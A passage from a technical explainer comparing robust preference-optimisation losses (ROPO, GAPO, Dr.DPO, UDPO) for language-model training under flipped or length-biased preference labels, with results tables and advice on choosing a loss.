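| ROPO's loss only | 89.2 | 87.6 | 86.3 |
| Loss and filter | 89.4 | 88.2 | 88.1 |
| Loss, filter and new replies | 91.1 | 88.6 | 87.7 |

The paper's results show a larger gain from the loss than from the filter, although the paper calls the filter the most effective part of the method. With 40% of the preference labels flipped, the loss added 3.7 points and the filter added 1.7, while the new replies made no clear difference. Without added flips, the loss alone did slightly worse than DPO.

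ROPO's loss does not require an error rate, but users must still guess a similar quantity, the share of data to drop. Liang and colleagues recommend 20% and acknowledge that a fixed share may remove too much or too little.

### Errors that depend on length

The arguments for all these losses assume that flips are unrelated to the content of the replies, or at least that most answers to each kind of question are correct. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, tested what happens when errors instead favour shorter replies. Their own method, GAPO, assumes no error rate. For each batch of comparisons, it

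1. measures each pair's margin, which is how much more probable the model finds the preferred reply after adjusting for length;
2. shifts the model's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average margin fastest;
3. measures how far each pair's margin falls, then restores the weights;
4. trains on the batch, giving less weight to pairs whose margins fell furthest.

This geometric anchoring is based on the idea that a wrong label is more likely than a correct one to produce a fragile margin. The table shows what percentage of test pairs a 2.8-billion-parameter model ranked correctly.

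| Flip rate | Random flips: DPO | Dr.DPO | GAPO | Length-dependent flips: DPO | Dr.DPO | GAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.8 | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.8 |
| 10% | 62.3 | 65.4 | 65.6 | 51.7 | 62.1 | 63.3 |
| 20% | 62.9 | 64.2 | 64.9 | 54.3 | 49.2 | 58.3 |
| 30% | 58.5 | 62.7 | 62.8 | 54.3 | 48.3 | 56.6 |
| 40% | 57.0 | 58.8 | 59.8 | 52.0 | 44.9 | 52.0 |

With random flips, Dr.DPO was better than DPO at every rate. With length-dependent flips, it was 10 points better at a 10% rate but worse from 20% onwards, and it eventually ranked most pairs wrongly. A simple calculation suggests why. If longer replies originally won half the comparisons and all the flips fall on those, a 20% flip rate makes the shorter reply win 70% of the time. "Shorter is better" is then easy to learn, and the correct labels favouring longer replies look like exceptions, so a method that gives less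 weight to exceptions suppresses those correct labels.

GAPO did better than DPO at noise rates of 10% to 30%, but only matched it at 40%. Its weights only weakly separate right labels from wrong ones. In another test, where 20% of labels were flipped at random, 30% of the labels in the lowest-weighted fifth were wrong, compared with 17% in the highest-weighted fifth.

GAPO's advantage may also have little to do with rater error. On a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, it beat SimPO, a similar method without the anchor, by 3.6 points without flips (35.7% against 32.1%) and by 2.7 points with 20% random flips (27.8% against 25.1%). The flips lowered both methods' scores by seven or eight points. Dr.DPO scored 27.4% with flips, about the same as GAPO. Cho and colleagues also report that a GAPO training step takes roughly twice as long as a SimPO step.

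Estimating a separate error rate for each pair can work much better if the errors depend on something the learner can measure. *When Human Preferences Flip* uses the same loss as UDPO, but replaces ε̂ with a rate that a small model, trained alongside the policy, predicts for each pair. If the predicted rate is above 50%, the label counts as evidence for the other reply. With 40% of UltraFeedback labels flipped, a 1-billion-parameter model ranked 71% of test pairs correctly, compared with 54% for ROPO, 52% for DPO and 48% for rDPO. The test favoured this method because the small model used length, which alone explained 87% of the variation in the simulated error rates. With human labels, the method might treat a genuine preference for short replies as an error.

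### Choosing a loss

If a developer has measured the error rate and the errors seem unrelated to content, UDPO set to that rate is the best-supported choice. It has the same ideal solution as rDPO, but slightly overestimating the error rate does much less harm. When the rate is below about 10%, plain DPO loses so little that a correction may not be worth the trouble.

If the error rate is a rough guess, whether it is safer to guess high or low depends on the loss. The three-day repeat test described earlier was compatible with error rates from about 12% to 31%. With UDPO, a developer could assume 30% and accept some exaggeration of strong preferences. With rDPO, assuming 12% would be safer.

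If the error rate is unknown, the sigmoid loss is a reasonable default, perhaps with a small share of the DPO loss as in ROPO. Another option is to train with several values of ε̂ and test the resulting models on held-out comparisons. The held-out labels contain errors too, but uniform flips don't change which model does better on average. A model that ranks a fraction a of pairs correctly agrees with a fraction ε + (1−2ε)·a of the noisy labels. At a 30% error rate, models with accuracies of 70% and 65% would agree with 58% and 56% of the labels, a difference that takes a few thousand test pairs to detect.

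This check fails if the raters share a bias, because the test labels contain it too. Before choosing any of these losses, a developer should have more careful raters rejudge a few hundred of the same pairs, then compare how often each group chose the longer reply. If the original raters chose it much less often, collecting new labels for the affected pairs is safer than relying on a robust loss.
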